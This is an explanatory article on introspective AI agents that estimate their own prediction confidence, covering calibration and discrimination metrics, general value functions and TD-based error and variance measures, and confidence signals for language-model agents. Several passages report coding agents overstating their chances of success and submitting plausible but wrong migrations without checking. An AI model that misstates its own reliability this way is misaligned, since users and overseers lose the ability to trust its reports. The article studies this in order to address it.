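# Introspective AI agents: monitoring one's own prediction confidence as a guide to safer adaptation

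## What it means for an agent to monitor its own confidence

An introspective agent is an AI system that estimates how reliable its own predictions are and uses the estimate to decide what to do, what to learn and what to tell people. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and has to deal with the results over many steps, such as a household robot or a language model that writes and runs code. Its confidence is its estimate of how likely it is that a prediction or answer is right, or that an attempt at a task will succeed. Researchers proposed introspective agents in 2016 for reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and most current work concerns agents built on language models. Introspection matters for safety because an agent that learned its habits in one setting will meet others, where its predictions may fail without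 any outward sign. If its confidence fell when its accuracy fell, it could check, ask or stop before doing damage.

*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a real chat-bot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. One line calls `_.sample()`, a function from the JavaScript library lodash, to pick three venues at random. The function returns three venues in lodash 3.10.1, but in version 4.17.21 it ignores the count and returns one. JavaScript does not check the number of arguments, so the line still runs, but the plugin ends up with an empty list of venues. Six tests then fail, with error messages that mention only the test file and not lodash.

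Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair this. If it doesn't estimate its own reliability, it assumes that `_.sample()` works as it did in the training data, looks for the fault near the failing tests and edits there. An agent that monitored its confidence could first predict what the call returns and then run it. On seeing one venue where it expected three, it could lower its confidence in its other predictions about the new version. It would then have a reason to read the library's changes, or to tell the maintainer that it is unsure, before editing the code. Agents seldom do this unprompted. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the repository and the installed library but no hints, most runs consulted no information about the upgrade.

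Monitoring confidence is easier when something visibly fails, because an explicit error alerts the agent to a problem it would otherwise have to detect itself. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes agents that make a valid-looking migration to a new library version without working out how the behaviour has changed. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

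### Three claims about introspection

An agent introspects, in the functional sense, when it forms and uses estimates about its own knowledge, predictions or internal states. This does not show whether the agent is conscious. Partly for that reason, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) chose a "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report.

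Under so broad a heading it is easy to run together three claims of rising strength:

1. The agent outputs a number that correlates with its accuracy.
2. The agent uses that number to change its behaviour.
3. The number comes from privileged access, meaning information the agent has about itself that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs.

An agent's confidence often correlates with its accuracy without guiding what it does. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before each problem and again after each answer. The models were correct more often when their scores were higher. But they did not consistently reason longer about problems they had scored low, and an outside controller was needed to trigger second attempts based on the scores.

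An agent can use a confidence estimate without having privileged access to its own states. A household robot that logs its failures room by room, and slows down in rooms with a bad record, acts on a decent confidence estimate that anyone with the log could compute. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects to the lightweight definition of introspection because it does not require privileged access. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the thermometer on waking. The subject correctly reports a fever, but few people would call that introspection. The paper reserves the word for a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets an even stricter standard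 and argues that current evidence does not meet it.

The robot's log is enough for deciding when to stop. Privileged access matters when people are deciding whether to question the agent instead of building a separate monitor. If an outsider could get the same number from the transcript just as easily, the agent's own report adds little.

### Monitoring and control

The distinction between having an estimate and acting on it comes from the psychology of metacognition, which studies how people assess and regulate their own thinking. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control carries information back to start, continue or end an activity. They compared monitoring and control to listening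 and speaking on a telephone. Control needs monitoring because, like speaking, it brings in no information.

They treated people who monitor their own minds as imperfect measuring devices, whose distortions a psychologist can study much as an optician studies a telescope's. A system can use a distorted reading to guide its behavior, but with worse results. In one experiment they report, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49% of the items.

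An agent can also monitor its confidence without using it to control what it does, or exercise control without monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) bases its tests for language models on this distinction. A coding agent that gives its patch a 30% chance of success and submits it anyway is monitoring its confidence but not acting on it. If it instead requests human review of every patch, it exercises control without monitoring, and the reviewer can't tell from the requests which patches most need attention. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the evidence for monitoring in language models is stronger than the evidence for control. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. They find that models predict their own success better than chance, but that these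 predictions generally do not lead to reliable changes of strategy. They also find that authors use the word "metacognition" for almost any kind of self-revision, so it helps to ask exactly what a system monitors and what it does with the result.

Computer scientists were building such loops well before language models. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues described an architecture that generated expectations about its own behaviour, watched for violations and diagnosed the cause. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) follows this tradition. Its agent, SAMI, introduces online students to one another. When a user complains, SAMI searches an explicit model of its own tasks to find the step that produced the mistake. It handled 15 of 20 constructed cases correctly from start to finish, but it only locates errors that someone else has noticed.

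In an overview of the field, *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) finds many error detectors but very little work on how a system should allocate its effort. He adds that an accurate detector does not necessarily improve results, because the system still has to find a better answer after detecting an error. An inaccurate detector can still be useful. In one system, fewer than half of the flagged errors were real, yet overall accuracy reached 0.877.

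### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of change

Researchers call uncertainty reducible, or epistemic, if more experience would remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if it comes from randomness in the world. Suppose the coding agent thinks lodash is equally likely to still return three venues or to return one. If it returns three, the agent's patch will pass nine times in ten because the test suite is flaky. If it returns one, the patch will certainly fail. The agent's confidence that the patch will pass is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. The variance of the outcome is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, of which 0.045 comes from the flaky suite and 0.2025 from not knowing how lodash behaves. Running one line of code to check what lodash returns would remove the larger part, about four fifths of the total.

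The 45% figure does not show any of this. An agent that understood lodash perfectly but faced a test that fails at random 55% of the time would report the same number, and it would gain nothing from investigating further. The boundary also depends on what the agent can observe. A test that fails "at random" because two processes race each other may be predictable to an agent that can read the timing logs.

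Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. If x is what the agent sees and y is the outcome it predicts, the input distribution p(x) may change while the relation between x and y stays the same. This could happen when an agent trained mostly on JavaScript gets a project in a rare language.

Alternatively, the frequencies of the outcomes, p(y), may change. For example, a symptom might appear in 60% of the failures caused by a dependency and in 20% of all other failures. If dependencies cause a tenth of failures, an agent that sees the symptom should be 25% confident that a dependency is to blame. If a round of upgrades raises their share to half, the agent should be 75% confident when it sees the same symptom.

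Last, the relation between inputs and outputs, p(y | x), may change, as it did with lodash. This is the hardest of the three for self-monitoring. An agent can spot unfamiliar inputs before it sees any outcome, but the call to `_.sample()` is identical before and after the upgrade. The agent has to observe a result or treat the new version number as a reason for doubt. *Metacognitive Artificial Intelligence in Vision Foundation Models* (Rifat, Sayyed and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats checking inputs for shift and estimating whether an output is wrong as separate tasks.

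Even strong agents struggle when something changes in the middle of a task. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents' work partway through and resumed it twice, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change to the world, the goal or the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed runs and 25% of the changed ones. Where the change made earlier evidence stale, none of the 17 systems succeeded in both runs. Stricter grading probably explains some of the drop, because a changed run can carry extra requirements, such as preserving a collaborator's edits, and missing one fails the whole run. The benchmark measures completion rather than confidence, so it does not show whether the agents became less confident after the change.

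The changed goals in that benchmark also introduce uncertainty about what people want. Confidence monitoring deals with uncertainty about facts: what will happen, whether an answer is right, and whether an attempt will succeed. Running `_.sample()` shows how many venues it returns, but not whether the coffee drinkers want three venues in their poll. An agent could correctly predict every consequence of a patch and still deliver something nobody asked for, so even a highly confident agent needs to ask people about their goals.

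### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence estimate has two properties, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The table shows ten invented predictions from two agents that attempt the same tasks with the same results.

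| Task | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | success |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | success |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | success |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | success |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | failure |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | success |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | success |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | failure |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | failure |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | failure |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.00 | |
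| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 | |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, Agent A succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rated 0.9 and 40% of those it rated 0.5. Both gaps are 0.10, so its ECE is 0.10. Agent B reports a confidence of 0.6 on every task and succeeds on 60% of them, so its ECE is zero.

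AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is chance level. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. For agent A, the success has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. For agent B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

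So agent B is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its failures from its successes. If both agents ask for help when their confidence is below 0.7, agent A asks on five tasks, including three of its four failures, while agent B asks on all ten. With a threshold of 0.5, agent B would never ask.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0; lower is better. It reflects both properties. Agent A's score of 0.21 consists of 0.01 for miscalibration and 0.20 for the mixture of successes and failures within its two groups. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, so its score of 0.24 comes entirely from the mixture.

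The opposite fault is confidence that ranks well but is far too high. If agent A had reported 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its calibration error would be 0.37. Real models show the same pattern. Cao and colleagues measured the confidence scores that models gave after answering 100 test problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same AUROC (0.745 and 0.737), but their calibration errors were 0.112 and 0.528. Coding agents are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one agent estimated a 72% chance of success before any code was written, and a second agent estimated 78% midway through. The three models in that study solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks.

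A developer with labelled examples can often repair calibration from outside the model, by learning how often it succeeds when it reports a confidence of 0.95. Cao and colleagues fitted such a correction for each model, combining the scores from before and after the answer, and reduced the calibration error for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.149. Of the three models they show in detail, Gemma 4 had the lowest corrected error, 0.044, but also the weakest discrimination. A low calibration error on its own is therefore poor evidence that an agent can tell when it is about to fail. The groups in the table are also so small that one different result would change a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

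### Two senses of adaptation

"Adaptation" can mean that an agent adjusts to a changed world, or that further training changes the agent itself. In the lodash case, the agent might see the single venue, switch to the newer function `_.sampleSize()`, which does return three, and finish the job without any change to its underlying model. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, feedback from the world reaches a language model mostly as text in its context window, the text it can process at once. It reaches the weights, the numbers that training sets, only if developers use records of the agent's work for further training. Updates to notes and databases that persist between sessions, like the one SAMI revises, are adaptation of the first kind, because the model that produces the confidence estimate stays the same.

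When only the world changes, an agent's method of estimating confidence stays the same, and its estimates should drop where its accuracy drops. Further training can change the estimates along with the agent's skills. Van Duijn and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose answer probabilities were less well calibrated after training on human feedback than before. Developers therefore have to measure calibration again after each round of further training, even if the tasks have not changed.

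## Confidence as a learned prediction in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning agents keep learning after deployment, so a calibration test run before release soon becomes outdated. The 2016 proposal for introspective agents was that such an agent should keep its own confidence estimates current by learning to predict its errors with the same method it uses for its other predictions.

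### General value functions

That method starts from the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each situation onward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended the idea from reward to any signal an agent can observe. The result is a general value function (GVF), a prediction specified by three choices:

- the signal to add up, which later papers call the cumulant
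- the policy, meaning the way of behaving that the prediction assumes
- the discount, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later readings count

The GVF is the expected value of the return, G = C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the next three readings of the signal. With a constant discount γ of 0.9, the next reading has a weight of 1 and the reading ten steps after it has a weight of about 0.35. With a discount of 0, only the next reading counts. Sutton and colleagues give the example of predicting how many more moves a game will last, where the signal is 1 on every move.

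An agent could learn a GVF by waiting for the whole return and comparing it with the prediction. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. After each step from a state s to a state s′, it compares the prediction V(s) with the slightly better-informed one now available:

δ = C + γV(s′) − V(s)

The difference δ is the TD error. The agent then moves the old prediction a fraction α, the step size, towards the new one:

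V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a robot predicts the colour of the wall it will meet if it keeps driving up. The signal is 0 before contact and the wall's hue on contact, and the discount is 1 until contact and 0 afterwards. In the middle of the room, the robot predicts a hue of 100. It then moves one cell closer to the wall, where its stored prediction is 60. The TD error is 0 + 60 − 100 = −40, so with a step size of 0.1 the prediction for the middle of the room falls to 96 before the robot has reached the wall.

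Sutton and colleagues ran many general value functions (GVFs), each a learned predictor, in parallel on a mobile robot. Each GVF could learn from whatever the robot was doing, even when it was predicting the results of a different policy. They define accuracy as how closely a GVF's predictions match the true expected returns, and concede that an agent can rarely measure this exactly. A GVF also outputs a single number, with no indication of how far the agent should trust it.

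### Predicting the agent's own errors

Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, proposed using additional general value functions (GVFs) to estimate an agent's confidence in its predictions. Earlier work had predicted external signals such as battery level or joint position. An agent's internal signals can also serve as cumulants, including its prediction errors, the changes in its weights and the record of where it has been. The agent could then use one learning rule for both its predictions and its confidence in them. The extra computation grows linearly with the number of input features, so a robot could do it in real time.

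*Introspective Agents* is a four-page position paper. Its only illustration is a simulated robot that wanders through a 3×3 grid and predicts the hue of the wall in each direction. The robot has no task or reward, and the paper does not compare it with a robot that lacks the confidence measures, so the paper does not measure any benefit from them.

It offers three measures: visitation, expected squared TD error and variance. Visitation is a substitute for counting how often the agent has been in a state. The signal is 1 on every step, and the discount is 0 in the version described in Sherstan's *Representation and General Value Functions* (2020). The TD error is then 1 − V(s). With a step size of 0.1, each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and 1, so a prediction that starts at 0 reaches 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n visits, or 0.65 after 10 visits and 0.995 after 50.

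The true value of this GVF is 1 in every state, including states the robot has never entered. The measure is informative only because the estimates start at 0 and have not yet converged. If they started at 1, every TD error would be 0 and the robot would look equally experienced everywhere. The error measure's estimates must instead start high, as they do in the grid world, so that unvisited cells count as unreliable.

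Counting visits is easy with a table that has one entry per cell. Larger agents describe each state by a set of features, and a new state usually shares some of them with old ones. Sherstan calls the method naive because it overcounts features that rarely change. For example, a robot that enters an unfamiliar room under familiar lighting could get a high visitation score on its first step.

Expected squared temporal-difference (TD) error is a general value function (GVF) whose signal is δ², the squared TD error of another GVF. To see how it differs from visitation, suppose a robot has touched one wall 50 times and correctly predicts its hue as 60. The hue prediction and the error estimate both use a step size of 0.1, and the error estimate has settled at 0. Someone then repaints the wall to a hue of 200.

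| Visit after repainting | Predicted hue | Squared error | Error estimate afterwards | Visitation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 19,600 | 1,960 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 15,876 | 3,352 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 86.6 | 12,860 | 4,302 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 125.6 | 5,536 | 5,434 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 193.4 | 43 | 884 | 1.000 |

Visitation stays near 1 throughout, and even rises, while the predictions are badly wrong. The error estimate responds late. After the first visit, it corresponds to an error of about 44 (the square root of 1,960), while the prediction is still off by 126. By the thirtieth visit, the prediction is within 6 of the truth, but the estimate still corresponds to an error of about 30. A larger step size would shorten the delay both when errors grow and when they shrink, but it would also make the estimate fluctuate more whenever the signal is noisy.

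If a wall has always been equally likely to show 60 or 200, the best prediction is 130. That prediction is wrong by 70 every time, so the squared error stays around 4,900, close to its peak for the repainted wall. A robot that looked only at the error estimate could not tell reducible uncertainty, where it still has something to learn, from irreducible uncertainty, where it has nothing left to learn.

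Sherstan and colleagues argue for using several measures together. In their grid, the upper wall is noisy and the robot prefers to move up and left. In the upper-left corner, visitation is high in both directions, but predicted error is high only for the upward prediction, so the robot has reason to trust only its leftward prediction. In the opposite corner, low visitation is enough reason for caution.

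None of these numbers is a probability of being right, so none can be calibrated in the sense of the previous section. Sherstan's thesis treats them as evidence an agent could use to form its confidence, and suggests adding them to the description of the world that the agent uses to choose its actions. Sherstan found no earlier system that did this, though designers had used such measures to adjust rewards or trigger hand-written rules.

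### Learning the variance of the return

The grid world's error measure covers only one step, which is a weakness when the prediction covers more. Once a cell two moves from the noisy wall predicts 130 and its neighbour does too, the TD error between them is 0. A robot in the farther cell would then have no reason to doubt its prediction, even though that prediction will be off by 70 from the hue the robot eventually observes.

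The variance of the return reflects all future rewards, and it matters when choosing between policies with the same average return. Sherstan gives the example of a self-driving car that can drive slowly and always arrive, or drive fast and occasionally crash. If the rewards for speed exactly offset the penalties for accidents, the two policies have equal value and only the variance distinguishes them.

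The 2016 paper suggested computing variance from a pair of GVFs and admitted that the procedure was somewhat involved. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, found a simpler way. Their target is the λ-return, a version of the return that mixes observed readings with the agent's own later predictions. The trace parameter λ sets the mixture: at 1 the target uses only observed readings, and at 0 it uses one reading and then a prediction. The algorithm is a second TD learner stacked on the first, with these settings:

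- signal: δ², the squared TD error of the first learner
- discount: γ²λ², the square of the first learner's discount times the square of the trace parameter

The second learner outputs the variance estimate. When the first learner's discount is 0, the algorithm reduces to the expected squared TD error described above.

The proof that this works begins with the gap between the return and its true expected value, which the paper writes as j:

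G(t) − j(s) = δ + γλ[G(t+1) − j(s′)]

In words, the surprise over the whole future equals the surprise on the next step plus a discounted share of the surprise after that. The variance is the average of the square of this gap, and squaring the right-hand side gives three terms: δ², γ²λ² times the squared gap from the next state, and a cross term that multiplies the two surprises. The cross term averages to zero. Once the next step has happened, δ is a fixed number, and the return from s′ is on average exactly j(s′), so the remaining surprise is as likely to cancel as to add. What is left is

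v(s) = E[δ² + γ²λ²v(s′)]

where v is the true variance and E the average over what may happen next. This has the same form as the equation for an ordinary value function, so any TD method can learn it.

In one of the paper's test problems, an agent passes through four states in a row and receives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1 on leaving each. There is no discounting, and λ is 0.9. The equation gives a variance of 1 from the last state, 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81 from the state before it, then 2.47, and 3.00 from the start.

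The cross term vanishes only if the first learner's predictions are correct, but a confidence measure matters most when they are wrong. Sherstan and colleagues show that if the squared error of the value function in a given state and the cross term both stay within ε, the recursion is off by at most 3ε (twice the cross term plus the squared value error). In a later thesis, Sherstan tightened the assumption so that ε must cover the sum of the discounted cross terms along the whole future, and added that the effect of this accumulated error needs more study. The bound is also of limited use to the agent, which can't know ε without knowing how wrong its predictions are.

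The older, indirect approach estimates the variance as M − V², where V is the value and M is the learned second moment, the average of the squared return. When the two learners had equal step sizes, both methods performed about equally well on the four-state problem. When the value learner had the larger step size, V² grew faster than M, so the indirect estimate first fell well below zero, which is impossible for a variance. The direct method approached the right answer smoothly.

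The researchers also tested both methods with deliberately wrong value functions, held fixed for 80,000 steps in each of 120 runs. The indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied much more, so the direct method had the smaller overall error. The direct method's estimates tended to be too high, which is probably the safer direction for an agent deciding whether to trust itself, because some of its own mistakes get counted as uncertainty.

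The indirect estimates scatter because a small relative error in M, the expected squared return, can cause a large error in the variance. If returns average 100 with a variance of 1, M is 10,001, and an error of 1% in M shifts the variance estimate by about 100. The direct method works with squared errors, which are about the same size as the variance itself. Sherstan's thesis adds a test with 30 states described by only a few features. After three million steps, the direct estimates almost exactly matched the true variance, while the indirect ones deviated visibly.

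### Separating change from noise

Variance, like expected squared error, is high for the noisy wall and stays high. To detect that something has changed, an agent needs to compare its recent errors with its usual ones. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, defined such a measure of surprise:

surprise = |recent average of δ| ÷ usual spread of δ

The recent average is a moving average that gives more weight to later errors, and the spread is the standard deviation of all errors since learning began. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

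The measure separates the two walls because the average keeps the sign of each error. At the noisy wall, errors of +70 and −70 largely cancel, so the average divided by the spread of about 70 is usually below 0.3. At the repainted wall, the errors are 140, 126 and 113, all with the same sign. With 1,000 earlier errors that had a spread of 5, and a moving-average weight of 0.1, surprise would reach about 4 after three visits.

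Agents that ignore this distinction can behave badly. In *Investigating Curious Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ady and Pilarski rewarded a simulated agent for large prediction errors, and it favoured the action with a random payoff.

Surprise, too, can fail to reflect inaccurate predictions. It returns to a low value when the predictor relearns, but White notes that this also happens when large errors last long enough to raise the usual spread of errors. Surprise can therefore be low while the agent's predictions are still wrong. If a steady wall became noisy without changing its average hue, the errors would again largely cancel, so surprise would respond only weakly to a real loss of accuracy.

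White tested the idea on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, with two predictors. One used camera pixels to predict the time until a collision if the robot drove forward. The other predicted how much battery current the robot would draw if it turned on the spot. After several minutes of learning, White switched on a rule: if a predictor's surprise exceeded 0.2, the robot followed that predictor's policy (driving forward or turning on the spot) for 120 steps, then checked again. White then put a five-pound load in the cargo bay.

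Surprise rose sharply for the current predictor and barely changed for the collision predictor, as it should have, because the load changed the power needed to turn but not the distance to the walls. The robot turned on the spot until the current predictor had relearned, then resumed its normal routine. In the run that White plots, surprise rose a second time when the robot met a battery reading for which its prediction was still wrong, and the robot turned on the spot again for a shorter time.

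This goes further than the 2016 paper because an internal signal changed what a physical robot did. But White set the threshold by trial and error and wrote the response by hand. White reports that surprise fell faster after the robot was loaded than during initial learning, when it turned only occasionally. The thesis includes no comparison with a robot that carried the same load but kept to its old routine, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Whether a surprised robot should investigate, as this one did, or hold back depends on how dangerous its surroundings are.

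The surprise measure also rises only after the agent has made errors. A prediction of error based on the current state can warn of them in advance. Sherstan's thesis describes two follow-up studies that looked for such warnings on robot arms.

In *Confident Decision Making with General Value Functions* (2017), a person used a joystick to steer an arm around a circuit of waypoints. For about 4,200 steps the person always turned left at a fork, then chose freely between left and right. The arm's GVFs predicted the position of the shoulder joint about a second ahead. Once the choices varied, the expected squared error rose in the states leading up to the fork, before the person had committed to either side. The output of another GVF, which predicted this error estimate, rose even earlier. Visitation was lower on the right-hand branch, and White's measure spiked each time the person began to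 turn. The person controlled the arm throughout, so it made no decisions with these signals.

*Predictions, Surprise, and Predictions of Surprise* (2018) used a prosthetic arm that sends its sensor readings in 3,520-bit packets. One layer of GVFs predicted every bit one step ahead, and a second layer predicted the first layer's surprise over roughly the next 1,000 steps. After the arm had rested for two minutes, an experimenter pushed it 21 times, about once a minute. Surprise spiked at the pushes for bits that carried position, velocity and load. For those bits, the predictions of surprise rose after the first push and stayed high, largely regardless of what the arm was doing. The second layer had learned which sensors were often surprising, but not when the next push would come. The timing may have been impossible to learn, since nothing in the sensor readings indicated that a push was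 coming.

### Accurate predictions that do not anticipate

Expected error, variance and surprise all use TD errors as evidence of whether a prediction is trustworthy. Kearney and Pilarski object that low error can be a poor sign that a prediction is useful. Suppose a robot predicts, on each of 100 steps, whether it will be touching a wall one step later, and it touches the wall for 20 steps in the middle. A predictor that repeats the current touch reading is wrong only twice, just before contact begins and just before it ends, for a total squared error of 2. Another predictor anticipates both changes but is off by 0.2 on every step, for a total of 4. The repeating predictor has half the error but is useless for avoiding the wall.

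Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, found the same pattern in recordings of a person steering a robot arm. They trained two GVFs, identical except for their input features, to predict the elbow's angle about 2.5 seconds ahead. One GVF's predictions rose and fell before the elbow moved, but the other's, which only tracked the current angle, had lower error both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. They compare predictions to beliefs, which in epistemology must be justified as well as true to count as knowledge, and conclude that a record of accuracy is not enough justification.

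This is a serious problem for an introspective agent, because a confidence measure trained on errors would favour the tracker. In the touch example, the tracker's errors all fall on the steps where contact begins or ends. A good error predictor could in principle learn to assign it low confidence at those steps, but only with features that show a wall approaching. An error predictor that shares the tracker's inputs also lacks those features.

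In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) studied the problem in a system where predictions build on one another. Their agent moved around a square pen, 30 blocks on each side, in the video game Minecraft. It saw 100 randomly chosen pixels of its camera image and sensed whether it was touching something. One general value function (GVF) predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two more GVFs used its output as their signal to predict whether the agent could touch something if it turned left or right.

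The researchers built two versions of this system. In one, the touch predictor had a rich set of features. In the other, its only input was a bias bit, a feature that is always 1. A predictor with one constant input can hold only one number at a time, so its prediction drifts towards whatever the agent has just felt. The left and right predictors had the same rich features in both versions.

They scored the predictors with RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, another measure from White's thesis. White designed it for predictions about policies the agent isn't currently following, where directly checking accuracy would mean interrupting the robot to try each policy. RUPEE multiplies each TD error by a record of the recently active features and averages the result. It is high when the errors still correlate with some feature, which means the predictor could improve by changing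 that feature's weight, and near zero when they no longer correlate with any feature.

White had good evidence that RUPEE works as a measure of learning progress. On a mobile robot, the average RUPEE of 245 predictors followed much the same curve over time as their measured error, and both jumped when White reversed the sign of every weight halfway through. RUPEE also takes little computation. In another run, the robot updated 2,500 predictions about 300 policies, along with their RUPEE scores, in 91 milliseconds per step. But White also points out that the quantity RUPEE estimates can be zero for an inaccurate prediction, because it measures how close a predictor has come to the best its features allow. A predictor whose only feature is a bias bit can reach that limit and still predict poorly.

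Kearney and colleagues ran both versions for 250,000 steps in each of 30 trials. The bias-bit touch predictor accumulated less RUPEE than the feature-rich one, so an agent that chose by this score would have kept it. But the predictors built on it made serious errors. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the right-hand predictor indicated a wall to the right before the turn had begun, and the left-hand predictor indicated a wall to the left even as the agent turned away. The RUPEE scores of these predictors were only slightly worse than those of their counterparts built on the feature-rich predictor. The researchers could see the failure because the pen was simple enough for them to work out the correct predictions.

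To address this, they looked at how the predictor learns. They gave each feature its own step size and let the agent adjust it. The step size grows if successive updates to the feature's weight go in the same direction and shrinks if they go in opposite directions. A feature that contributes a lot to the prediction and whose weight has stabilized should then have a large weight w and a small step size α, so they scored each predictor by the average of |w|/α.

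Step sizes alone were enough to distinguish the good left and right predictors from the bad ones. They shrank as the good predictors learned, but stayed at around 0.25 for the predictors built on the tracker, which never found a stable pattern. For the touch predictors, the step sizes ended up similar in both versions, and only the combined score distinguished them, because the weight on the bias bit remained small.

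The test compares one set of features chosen to be adequate with one chosen to be hopeless, in a single environment. Kearney and colleagues did not try the score on predictors of middling quality, where an agent would need it most, or test whether an agent that kept only its high-scoring predictions would make better decisions. The score measures whether a predictor has found relevant features, not how likely its next prediction is to be right. An agent would still need an error or variance estimate to decide how much to trust a particular prediction.

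## Sources of confidence in language-model agents

The robots in the previous section learned how far to trust a prediction by seeing how earlier ones had turned out. A language-model agent usually can't do this while it works, because its weights stay fixed and it seldom gets feedback on whether its results were right. Its confidence has to come instead from the probabilities it computes as it writes, a comparison of several attempts, its own answer when asked how confident it is, or a separate model fitted to records of earlier runs.

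### Token probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible token. One confidence score is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. This penalizes long answers, since twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. The geometric mean of those probabilities corrects for length and gives 0.95. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

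A language model computes token probabilities as it generates text, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, but many providers of closed models do not expose them. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" appears uncertain even though both answers name the same city. A model can also give a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

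### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure output consistency, a developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how much the answers agree. Because differently worded answers can mean the same thing, semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023.

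Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If each wording is its own group, the entropy is 1.28. Merging the three Paris groups gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and sampling cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the model wrongly answered "Lyon" ten times, the entropy would be zero. Sampling is harder to apply to agents, because their actions must be compared by their consequences. Two commands that differ by one character may delete different folders, and two very different series of commands may leave a computer in the same state.

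### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model generates as text, usually a number from 0 to 100. It uses a few extra tokens and works with any model. In a related method, P(True), the developer gives the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This needs access to token probabilities and one more call to the model.

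In early work on self-judgement, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, and could assess whether their own claims were valid (as described by Lin and colleagues). They also introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", which predicts whether a model can answer a question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* extends this to agents with P(IS), the probability that an agent built on a particular model will succeed at a task, given what it has seen so far.

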